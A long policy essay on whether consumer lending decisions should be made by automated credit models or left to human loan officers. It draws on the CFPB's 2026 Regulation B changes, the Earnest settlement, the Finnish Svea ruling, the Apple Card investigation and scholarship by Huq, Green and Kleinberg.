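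In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, also known as disparate impact, from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of which it said were opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule was published on April 22, 2026. It took effect on July 21, and Regulation B now states that ECOA does not recognize disparate impact. Two days later, the CFPB changed its review procedures to match. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that it deleted a paragraph explaining that courts accept three ways of proving lending discrimination, including disparate impact.

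Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and since 2024 courts generally no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A lender that relies on the rule has some protection, since ECOA shields acts done in good faith under an official regulation even if a court later strikes down the regulation. That protection doesn't extend to other laws. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under various state laws, as National Mortgage Professional points out.

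For unsecured personal loans, the federal change has reduced the legal risk from the model but not from staff overrides. A federal examiner is unlikely to question a neutral input such as a college's default rate unless something suggests that the lender meant to discriminate. Staff overrides that favor applicants of one race are as unlawful as before.

### Why examiners look at overrides

The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* gives federal examiners a shared list of warning signs. Signs of possible direct discrimination in underwriting include vague or unduly subjective criteria, a lack of clear guidance on overrides, poor records of the reasons for overrides, and a relatively high percentage of overrides. Paying loan officers by volume is also on the list. The agencies wrote the procedures with home loans in mind but apply the same principles to other credit. The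 CFPB still uses the procedures, apart from the passages on disparate impact.

The procedures explain why discretion worries examiners. A clearly strong applicant will be approved and a clearly weak one declined, whoever handles the file. In a close case, the officer has more room to choose, and the result may depend on how much she helps the applicant. In one example, a car lender helps a non-minority couple clear up an outdated court judgment on their credit report but declines a minority couple without discussing theirs.

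The invented lender sends only the close cases, those in its referral band, to officers. Human review may correct the most errors in these cases, but they are also where discrimination is most likely, according to the procedures.

Examiners can test overrides by comparing files. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) tells them to collect the number of each type of low-side override (approval below the cutoff score) and high-side override (denial above it), along with any guidance given to staff. Suppose the lowest-scoring white applicant approved through a low-side override had 122 points, and the officer's reason was ten years with the same employer. The examiner then looks for declined minority applicants with at least 122 points and a similar work history. If the examiner finds one with 126 points, management has to explain the difference. For high-side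 overrides, the examiner takes the reason for declining a minority applicant and checks whether white applicants with the same problem, and no better scores, were approved.

Examiners are also instructed to identify requests to reconsider score-based denials and check that management handled them consistently across groups. A lender that reopens files only for people who complain persuasively could therefore create a new disparity while trying to correct errors.

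None of this makes overrides unlawful, and the appendix states that the absence of any of its recommended controls is never a violation by itself. But a lender that allows overrides has to write guidance, record reasons and defend individual comparisons, while a lender that allows none avoids most of that work. Without overrides, no one can correct the decision for the woman with the missing credit limit. Evidence of how much discretion harms borrowers comes from researchers' separate studies of loan data, not from examiners' concern.

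The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026) still reflect this concern after the July changes. Examiners should look for features that may raise the risk of discrimination, including "discretion over product selection, underwriting, or pricing". They also ask whether the lender periodically tests its models for fair-lending risks. One of the five modules covers models, so fully automated lenders are also subject to examination.

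### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office looked at both the staff and the model at the lender Earnest, and the two parties settled in July 2025. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* lists the allegations about the staff and the model separately. Earnest denied all of them.

The allegations about staff concern how underwriters overrode the model's recommendations. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. A five-page appendix listed factors for them to consider but gave no policy for weighing them. An underwriter could offer an applicant with a job at a top law firm a discount even if the applicant's score called for a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances allegedly got different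 results, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

The allegations about the model concern the Cohort Default Rate of applicants' colleges, which Earnest used in its student loan refinancing model until September 13, 2017. The model was an interpretable scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen because they were "hypothesized to predict" default. Anyone at Earnest with access to the scorecard could have seen that an applicant's college affected the score, but the office alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. An interpretable model makes such an input visible, but someone still has to check how it affects different groups. Earnest allegedly designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the refinancing decisions.

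Earnest's notices had faults involving both staff and software. When employees declined someone, they picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times left out educational factors the models used. If the true reason wasn't there, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, and when it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out the reason, allegedly "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

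The settlement required Earnest to pay $2.5 million. The company must also test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, put controls on overrides, document every judgmental decision, and stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank. It must have methods to ensure "the use of interpretable models for credit underwriting", a term the settlement does not define. The settlement binds only Earnest and does not require a human final say. Massachusetts relied partly on ECOA and partly on its own consumer protection law, so the CFPB's new rule removes some of the support for a similar federal case, but the state still has its own statute.

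### How lenders test their models

Earnest's alleged failure to test seems to have been unusual among large lenders. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), the first empirical account of how American lenders look for discrimination in their models, draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals. They did not interview anyone from smaller institutions or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers favorably. The interviews predate the 2026 rule.

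Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for compliance, and the units follow roughly the same steps:

1. Staff rate each model by risk, with the highest ratings for models that directly affect consumers, such as underwriting and pricing.
2. They review the inputs for protected characteristics and close substitutes for them. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables.
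3. They compare the riskiest models' results across groups. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio. If a model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 45 / 60, or 0.75.
4. If the gap is large enough by the lender's own standard, they search for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well.

Lenders mostly don't know their applicants' race outside mortgage lending, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

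Lenders differ most in how they do the search in the last step. Many use "drop-one" analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This suits a small scorecard, but several interviewees thought it no longer worked for complex models. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy to give up to reduce a disparity, and some will give up none. One interviewee described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, because the original scored 0.50. The same interviewee objected that lenders let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, so a loss of that size should also be acceptable when the aim is to reduce a disparity.

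The fair-lending team usually only advises, and the business side decides whether to adopt the fairer model or take the legal risk. Many people on the team therefore have the information, and perhaps the time, for meaningful human involvement, but lack the authority. The separation of duties can also keep useful information from modelers. Many lenders do not let modelers see the test results because the lenders want to avoid any suggestion that they built race into a model. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it.

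Black and colleagues found that examinations drove lenders to do this testing much more than the fear of private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender told them that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Federal examiners have now stopped asking about disparate impact, which matters for anyone who would let the system decide and rely on outcome testing. Some lenders will keep testing because of state law, mortgage law or the chance that a later administration reverses course, but we can't tell from the study how many.

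### State laws that move toward human review

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closest to the European approach. The state's privacy agency finalized them in September 2025, and businesses must comply from January 1, 2027 if they already use the technology for significant decisions, which include lending. The rules apply when the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them if a person is genuinely involved, and the definition has three parts. The person must:

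- know how to interpret and use the system's output
- review and analyze the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This is close to the test in the European guidelines. An officer who signs 250 files a day would probably fail the second part. If the rules apply, the business must give notice, explain the decision on request and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision.

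California's rules apply to little of the information consumer lenders use, because the state privacy law they were made under exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions. That exemption covers most of what someone submits for a personal loan. It probably does not cover a sole trader's application for a business loan, because the federal act protects only people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes. The woman with the missing credit limit would therefore get little from California's rules unless she wanted the $9,000 for a business.

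Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given people a broader right to appeal adverse decisions, including lending decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to apply from January 1, 2027. The new law keeps a form of human review after an adverse decision, though apparently only to the extent commercially reasonable. A lender with 3,000 automatic declines a month might argue that this excuses it from reviewing most of them, so the enacted wording and any rules from the state's attorney general will matter a good deal.

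In September 2026 California banned firings decided by AI alone, after Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. The ban goes further than a right of appeal, which leaves the machine's decision standing until somebody objects, because it requires a person to take part before a worker loses her job. It applies only to employers, and no equivalent rule stops a California lender from declining a loan by computer.

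## The case for keeping the final decision with a person

There are several arguments for letting a person overrule a lender's system. Some support a human final say on every application, while others support only letting the applicant reach a person afterward. Some would also be weaker if models got better.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviewed the literature behind the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act and found three claims that link oversight to fairness. People can correct a system's errors and biases, answer for its decisions, and bring empathy to those decisions. Other writers add that each applicant deserves judgment as an individual and that a right to object is meaningless unless someone can change the result. The claim about correcting errors depends on how well reviewers spot them, which experiments can measure. The other claims rest mostly on principle.

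### Facts the model never had

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully do this.

A credit score, by contrast, is based on how other people repaid. When the invented lender's scorecard gives an applicant 15 points for one year at her address, the points reflect what happened with earlier borrowers who had also moved recently. A better model might use 500 facts instead of five and so compare her with people more like her, but the score would still depend on how those people repaid, so greater accuracy does not answer Binns's argument. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) makes a related argument about courts. She argues that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns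 in whole populations, which she considers incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

One objection is that loan officers generalize too. An officer who trusts an applicant for keeping one job for six years is relying on experience with other borrowers. Nobody can predict repayment without some idea of how similar people behaved. This makes strict individual justice harder to apply to a loan than to a question about the past, such as whether someone committed an offense. Lending is better suited to the more modest argument that a person can consider a relevant fact that nobody gave the model.

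German bank staff described such a case to researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), banks commonly use a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means rejection and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst. One adviser had assumed his bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually.

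Suppose a woman on leave applies to the invented lender. She normally earns $4,000 a month but receives $2,500 in benefits while on leave. With the new loan, her debt payments would be $1,000 a month, which is 40% of her present income but 25% of her salary. She returns to work in three months. The software uses her present income and declines her. An officer who has a letter from her employer can use the salary she will earn for 33 of the loan's 36 months.

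The lender could fix this by adding a return date to the form. The model could then handle parental leave as well as an officer does, and probably more consistently. But other applicants will have circumstances that the form doesn't ask about, and if a circumstance is rare, the model will have few past loans from which to learn how much it matters. Better models therefore weaken this argument but don't refute it.

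It is still a poor argument for having an officer approve every decision, because an officer who reads the same form and credit report as the software has no more facts to go on. She gets the employer's letter only if the applicant sends it or someone asks for it.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank to test investment advice from bankers who used an AI model but had the final say. They trained the model on about a million past personal loans from a lending platform, and it correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time. Twenty-seven bankers each looked at ten loans and advised whether to invest in them, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the model, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing.

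The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's only 70% of the time, so they were not simply copying it. Their advice was about three percentage points less accurate than the model's, but with so few bankers, that gap could be due to chance. Giving them the final say did no clear harm, but it did not improve accuracy either. The bankers were advising investors rather than deciding live applications, and they could not call borrowers to ask questions, which is where a loan officer should have an advantage.

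### What the Finnish tribunal objected to

A Finnish case shows what can go wrong when a lender judges someone entirely by his group. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults, and the company did not ask about his income. An outside scoring service had given him points for his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common poor credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

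The man asked why. The company first told him that its decision needed no justification, then pointed to the scoring service. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On March 21, 2018, the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if the company continued. Svea said it would appeal but never did.

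Supporters of a human final say can point out that an officer who asked about the man's income might have approved him. But the tribunal did not order Svea to have an officer decide. It objected to the information behind the decision, and an officer who refused the man on the same four facts would also have discriminated. AlgorithmWatch reads the ruling to mean that a lender may not refuse credit solely on a score that leaves out the applicant's own credit history. The ombudsman's office has said that automation by itself is not the problem. Svea could have complied with an automatic system that used each applicant's income and payment record.

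The Finnish tribunal's standard is also weaker than Binns's, which no model could meet. The tribunal accepts a prediction from an applicant's own payment record, even though that prediction still depends on how other people with similar records behaved. A better model could therefore meet its standard.

The man had no one at Svea who could explain the refusal and reverse it. The European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that a second Finnish authority ordered the company to tell a complainant about the logic and consequences of its automated decisions.

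### Who answers for the decision

One argument for keeping the final decision with a person is accountability, since nobody can sue software. Corrêa and colleagues explain that legal liability is supposed to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that software can neither pay compensation nor be deterred by a penalty. In their example, a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis can be held responsible for it.

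The argument is weaker in lending, because the lender is already legally responsible. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, has told banks that they are responsible for the legality of their lending process even if they buy credit assessments from an outside agency. The tribunal threatened Svea itself with the fine, and the student lender Earnest paid its settlement as a company. Neither case required the authorities to find an officer who had approved a particular decision.

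Putting an officer's name on each decision could make accountability worse. Some writers use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to a failure takes the blame for a system she barely controls. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite this concern from medicine and conclude that adding people to a decision does not by itself settle who is responsible for it. At the invented lender, an officer who has to approve 250 files a day might sign 20 declines caused by missing credit limits. Her employer could then blame her, although it would make more sense to hold accountable the manager who chose the data and set her workload.

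Even when a model is accurate, someone should be able to explain its decision to the applicant and defend it, because an applicant whom the lender rightly declined may still want to know why. But this need arises only when she asks, and the person who answers has to understand the system. HIIG found that many bank employees did not. Some could not say whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, and HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or distrust them too much. One credit risk expert told the researchers that "it's humans who make the decision", but in the traffic-light system that HIIG describes, humans mainly decide the yellow cases.

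### Respect and empathy

Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with a teacher who talks to a student who keeps failing, learns that he has a learning disability or is looking after his siblings, and gives him more time or extra support. A similar case in lending might be an applicant who missed four payments during a divorce two years ago and has paid on time since. Her credit report lists the missed payments but not the divorce.

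A survey suggests that many people want decision-makers to consider individual circumstances. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States each about decisions in one area, either mortgages, hiring, prison sentences or medical insurance. In the mortgage group, 72.5% found decisions by people acceptable, compared with 46.2% for automated decisions. Participants said that a person could see how someone came to look risky and whether their situation had improved. Some also mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may have little credit history.

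The same participants worried about officers' moods, prejudices and sales quotas. HIIG also lists prejudice against particular life circumstances among the things that can distort staff decisions. Empathy can itself be a fairness problem if officers feel it more readily for people like themselves, which is why American bank examiners compare how much help a lender's officers gave different applicants.

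The preference for human decisions also doesn't seem to come from a strong commitment to equal treatment between groups. When Bosri and colleagues had people choose between an accurate system that favored one group and a less accurate system that favored it less, 75% of those in the mortgage group leaned toward accuracy. But the survey's example of a favored group was brunettes, and people might have answered differently about race. The decisions were also hypothetical.

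In the savings-bank experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 130 of the bank's customers money to invest in ten personal loans. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and then chose again. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from AI, others that it came from a banker working with AI, and the rest that it came from a banker. Customers' final choices matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they believed a banker had worked with the AI than when they believed the advice came from AI alone, and the effect was larger for riskier loans. Customers who were told only about a banker did not differ significantly from those who were told she had used AI.

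A follow-up online experiment suggested that people responded to the banker out of emotional trust rather than because they expected better advice. Customers who followed the advice earned more because it was fairly good. The researchers warn that the same trust could hurt people if the AI were unreliable. An officer's name on a lender's letter may therefore make a bad decision easier to accept without improving it.

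The argument from respect depends least on the quality of the model. One participant in the mortgage group wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision", and no gain in accuracy would satisfy her. Taken literally, her view requires a person to make every final decision. But an officer who spends two minutes approving a rejection never meets the applicant, so it is hard to see how that officer shows the applicant any respect. A phone call would do more for the applicant, and the lender could offer one to everyone who wants it.

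### The right to object and the Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made new customers wait six months before it would consider raising a limit. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. He added, in a tweet quoted by PaymentsJournal, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though."

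Goldman then reviewed both couples' files again. Within days it raised the women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). For the report, the Department analyzed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of direct or indirect discrimination. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Goldman could also explain its decision for each person who had complained to the Department.

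Supporters of outcome testing can reasonably cite this case. The Department's statistical analysis could show whether the system treated women worse, which nobody could have learned from two couples. Someone reviewing individual files might have drawn the wrong conclusion from the gap between husband and wife.

The case also supports a right to object, since customers needed an explanation even though the Department found nothing unlawful in the system. The Department criticized the bank's customer service and transparency, and thought a more flexible way to review credit terms would have made customers feel more fairly treated. American law required the bank to explain a denial but not a low limit.

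The increases are harder to judge. If the women's original limits were sound, Goldman made an exception for two couples who had attracted a lot of attention. If the limits were too low, other applicants with similar files probably had the same problem but no public audience for their complaints. Either way, overriding decisions for the people who complain most publicly is a poor way to make a system fair.

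A right to object also depends on how the lender handles objections. Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* that Apple had failed to pass tens of thousands of customers' disputes on to Goldman. Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024) reports the settlement that followed, which concerned disputes and marketing rather than credit limits. But a request to reconsider a declined loan can get lost in the same way.

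### Review on request and the people who never ask

Most of these arguments support a more moderate position, human review on request, better than they support a human final say. An applicant who asks for review can supply facts the model lacked, hear an explanation from someone responsible, and deal with a person who has time to listen. The lender can still decide everyone else's applications quickly by automation.

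The main weakness of human review on request is that few applicants may ask for it. The hypothetical lender automatically declines 3,000 applicants a month. Suppose 200 of them would have been approved if their files had been correct and complete. If 5% of declined applicants ask for a review, whether or not they were wrongly declined, officers receive 150 requests, only 10 of them from wrongly declined applicants. Even if officers correct all 10 errors, the other 190 stand.

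The 5% figure is invented and assumes that people with a mistake in their file are no more likely to ask than anyone else. That assumption is probably too pessimistic if the lender gives useful reasons. The woman with the missing credit limit, for example, would have good reason to object to a notice that listed high card use. If 30% of the wrongly declined and 5% of the rest asked, officers would receive 200 requests, 60 of which would involve a real error.

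But reasons help only with mistakes that an applicant can recognize. Suppose a model underrates people who have never borrowed before. It would give "short credit history" as the reason, which is true, and the applicant would see nothing to object to. Some groups may also ask for a review more often than others. If the 200 errors fall equally on two groups, and 8% of one group ask for a review but only 2% of the other, officers will correct eight errors in the first group and two in the second. The review would then add to the difference in approval rates between the groups.

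Defenders of review on request can answer that the lender should use the errors it finds to look for others like them. If four of the 10 involve missing credit limits, staff can search all 3,000 declines for the same gap and rescore every applicant who has it. A few requests could then lead to dozens of corrections. This works for errors with a common cause, such as a fault in the data, but not for errors that stem from one applicant's unusual circumstances.

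Officers with the final say would see all 200 errors, and they would need to catch only 11 to beat review on request at the 5% rate. But they would also see 2,800 sound declines. If they corrected 20 errors and wrongly approved 1% of the sound declines, they would make 28 new mistakes. At about two minutes a file, the 3,000 files would take them about 100 hours a month, while 150 requests at 19 minutes each would take less than 48.

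The lender could use some of the hours saved to call declined applicants who haven't asked for anything. A random 150 would include about 10 of the wrongly declined, as many as there would be among the 5% who ask regardless of error. The officers would hear from people who didn't know they had grounds to object, and neither group's reluctance to complain would affect whom the officers called.

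## The case for letting the system decide and checking its results

Calling declined applicants takes officers' time, and some writers would rather have that time spent on the system. They would let it decide each application and have people design it, test it and monitor its results. They think a model treats similar cases alike, and that an investigator can examine it more closely than she can examine an officer.

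### The same file gets the same answer

A scorecard gives identical files the same total, while two loan officers may disagree about one file, and the same officer may decide it differently when tired. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that unconscious bias does the most harm when decisions are unstructured. It mentions an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each résumé.

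Officers' discretion can create a gap between groups that the model treated alike. Suppose that over two months the invented lender refers 600 applicants with scores just below the cutoff, 300 from each of two racial groups with the same mix of scores. The system recommends declining all of them, but officers approve 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the first group gets 60 loans and the second gets 30.

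This can happen without the officers disliking anyone. They may just have phoned more people in the first group. The gap might even be justified, if credit bureaus left out card limits more often for that group and the officers were correcting the records. The lender can tell why the gap arose only if the officers wrote down their reasons.

The lender's overall approval rates would barely show the gap. Suppose each group had 3,000 applicants and the model approved 2,000 from each. The overrides would raise those totals to 2,060 and 2,030, an adverse impact ratio of 0.985, which would not raise concern. The lender has to test the overrides separately to find the problem.

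Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened the racial gap in pretrial detention. Finding out how often loan officers do something similar would require lending data.

### Rerunning the decision

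Kleinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to prove discrimination. An officer accused of discrimination may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her decision. With a model, an investigator can change one fact in a declined applicant's file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

An investigator can rerun thousands of applications at once. If she reran the model's 2,000 applications without the 20-point deduction for attending a college with a high default rate, 125 declines would become approvals, 100 of them in one racial group. The test also works on a black-box model because she doesn't have to follow its calculation.

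Nobody can rerun an officer. She remembers the file, and she may take more care when she knows that someone is testing her.

Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the one that builds it from past data. People choose which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer and how to train the model, including on which past cases. The rest is largely mechanical. If one group does worse, the cause must be one of those choices or differences that already existed between the groups. An investigator with the same data can train her own model, and if it predicts much better, the lender may have built its model badly, perhaps on purpose.

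For these checks to work, the lender must keep the training data and every other component of the model, and outsiders must be able to experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) also accept that algorithms as people now use them can increase the risk of discrimination. A declined applicant can't run these tests herself, so she depends on an examiner, a court or the lender to run them.

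*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical measure that applies to both kinds of decision. It tests whether decisions favor members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. A lender could use it on its loan officers only after they had decided many real applications, but it can test a model on old files before the model declines anyone.

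### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examines the possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and the chance to take part, and concludes that none supports a general right. He writes about government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, that officials make in large numbers with plenty of past data. Consumer lenders also make many decisions with plenty of past data, although a private lender doesn't owe applicants the due process that a government does.

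Huq opens with a case that seems to refute his argument. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq replies that a reviewer who helps Taylor will also help people who were correctly refused. Reviewers can't easily tell an honest story from an invented one, and a person with no right to the benefit may take it from someone who needs it. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money or confidence, whether or not the system wronged them. In an example from Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades, and some succeed, which increases the number of errors.

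Huq finds support in American sentencing. Federal judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and nearly doubled in some districts. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts that the differences grew because judges were fitting sentences to offenders more closely. He also cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made a risk tool less accurate.

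If reviewers keep finding a fact the system lacks, Huq would add it to the system. He worries that correcting cases one at a time leaves the fault in place and may delay the repair. So he tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. He leaves open what else equality and privacy would require. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up his position as a call for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

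Under such a right, the woman with the missing credit limit could demand a system that handles missing limits properly, but not that an officer look at her file. Huq accepts this because he thinks a single error does not by itself show that anyone was wronged.

His argument is strongest against overrides based on opinion and weaker when the applicant has proof. A card statement showing a $10,000 limit leaves the reviewer little to guess about, and lending produces many such documents. The sentencing and probation studies concern judgments about character and future conduct, where proof is much scarcer.

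Huq also doubts that people are more respectful than machines. Having a powerful stranger examine one's failings can be humiliating, and software doesn't show contempt. Most of the people Bosri and colleagues asked about mortgages seem to disagree, but Huq expects attitudes to change.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green shares Huq's doubts about human reviewers but writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight required.

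Green thinks rules that give humans the final say make bad tools look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' freedom to disagree with it. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, all the court's doubts apply again. He would improve or stop using any tool that people often need to override.

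The rules also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but the chief had chosen the tool and the companies had supplied it.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, then get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. He would ban some uses outright. He cites predictive policing and police facial recognition as tools that critics consider unjust even when they work well. Better reviewers would only make such tools look more respectable. For other uses, an agency should ask how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It also needs experimental evidence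 that staff can oversee the tool. If a decision needs little judgment and the tool is trustworthy, Green accepts that the tool may decide mostly or entirely by itself.

Green thinks algorithms are better suited to pure prediction than to decisions that weigh a prediction against other goals, and judging who will repay a loan is close to pure prediction. But he counts a tool as trustworthy only if outsiders can see its code, its training data and how it was developed. Many commercial credit scores would fail that test because their formulas are secret. Consumers don't vote on lenders' models, so a bank supervisor would have to stand in for the elected body.

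While a tool is flawed, Green would by default leave the decision with people. Huq would answer that this may keep a worse decision-maker in place until the better one is ready.

### Objections and replies

Critics often say that a model learns from an unfair past, as when Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had trained a model on its staff's lending decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a lender should train its model to predict repayment instead, and that anyone who learned from the same skewed records would form the same wrong impressions. They add that a model sometimes needs data on race to correct for bias in another input. For example, if teachers write weaker references for Black students, only a model with data on students' race can learn that these students do better at college than their references suggest. But using race this way in lending would conflict with the ban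 on direct discrimination.

Repayment data are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. Suppose officers used to approve applicants from one group mainly when they had some weakness that was not recorded in the file. The records would make the whole group look riskier than it is, and a test that used the same records would not reveal the mistake. The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of people below the cutoff. If it made 100 such loans and 15% defaulted, the invented lender would lose $67,500 on the defaults and earn $42,500 on the rest, for a net cost of $25,000. Most lenders could afford that, but few are likely to do it voluntarily.

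Small groups are harder to protect by testing. If the two groups in the override example had equal chances of approval, a gap as large as 60 loans to 30 would appear by luck less than once in a thousand trials. With 30 applicants in each group instead of 300, the same rates would give six loans and three, and luck would produce a gap that size about a third of the time. The lender could add up results over several months or pool them with other lenders', though getting an answer for a small group may take a year or more. Kleinberg and colleagues note that models tend to predict less accurately for groups with few past cases. Leaving the decision to officers doesn't solve this, since each officer sees even fewer of these applicants than the lender does.

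An automated error also spreads further. An officer who misreads overtime pay gets some of her own 500 files a month wrong, while a model with the same fault could affect all 10,000 applications. Defenders of automation answer that the lender can fix the model once and rescore everyone it harmed, whereas the officer's habit may never be noticed. That is a good answer if somebody is looking for the fault. It is weaker when many lenders buy the same score, because an applicant wrongly declined by one will probably be declined by the rest.

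Conditions also change, and a model's predictions rest on the assumption that the future will resemble its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues find this assumption plausible for predicting defaults among new credit card applicants from past ones, but much less so for rare events such as presidential elections. Recessions fall somewhere in between. The lender makes over 6,000 loans a month, so if it takes four months to notice that defaults are rising, it will have made about 25,000 loans using outdated risk estimates. Tracking early missed payments would help it notice sooner. Loan officers also rely on past experience, but one may hear that a local factory is closing before any borrower misses a payment.

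The hardest objection to answer is about unusual cases. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people's flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. In lending, forecasting repayment mostly doesn't have one, but deciding whether to overlook payments missed during a divorce might.

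The system itself can deal with part of the problem. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain their predictions about her are and how much harm a mistake would do. To allow for uncertainty, the invented lender could refer every file with a missing credit limit to an officer, whatever its score. The woman with 105 points would then reach a person without having to ask. No referral rule will anticipate every case, which is a reason to keep a way to complain. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to expose systemic faults, so his position leaves room for review on request as a source of information, even if not as a right.

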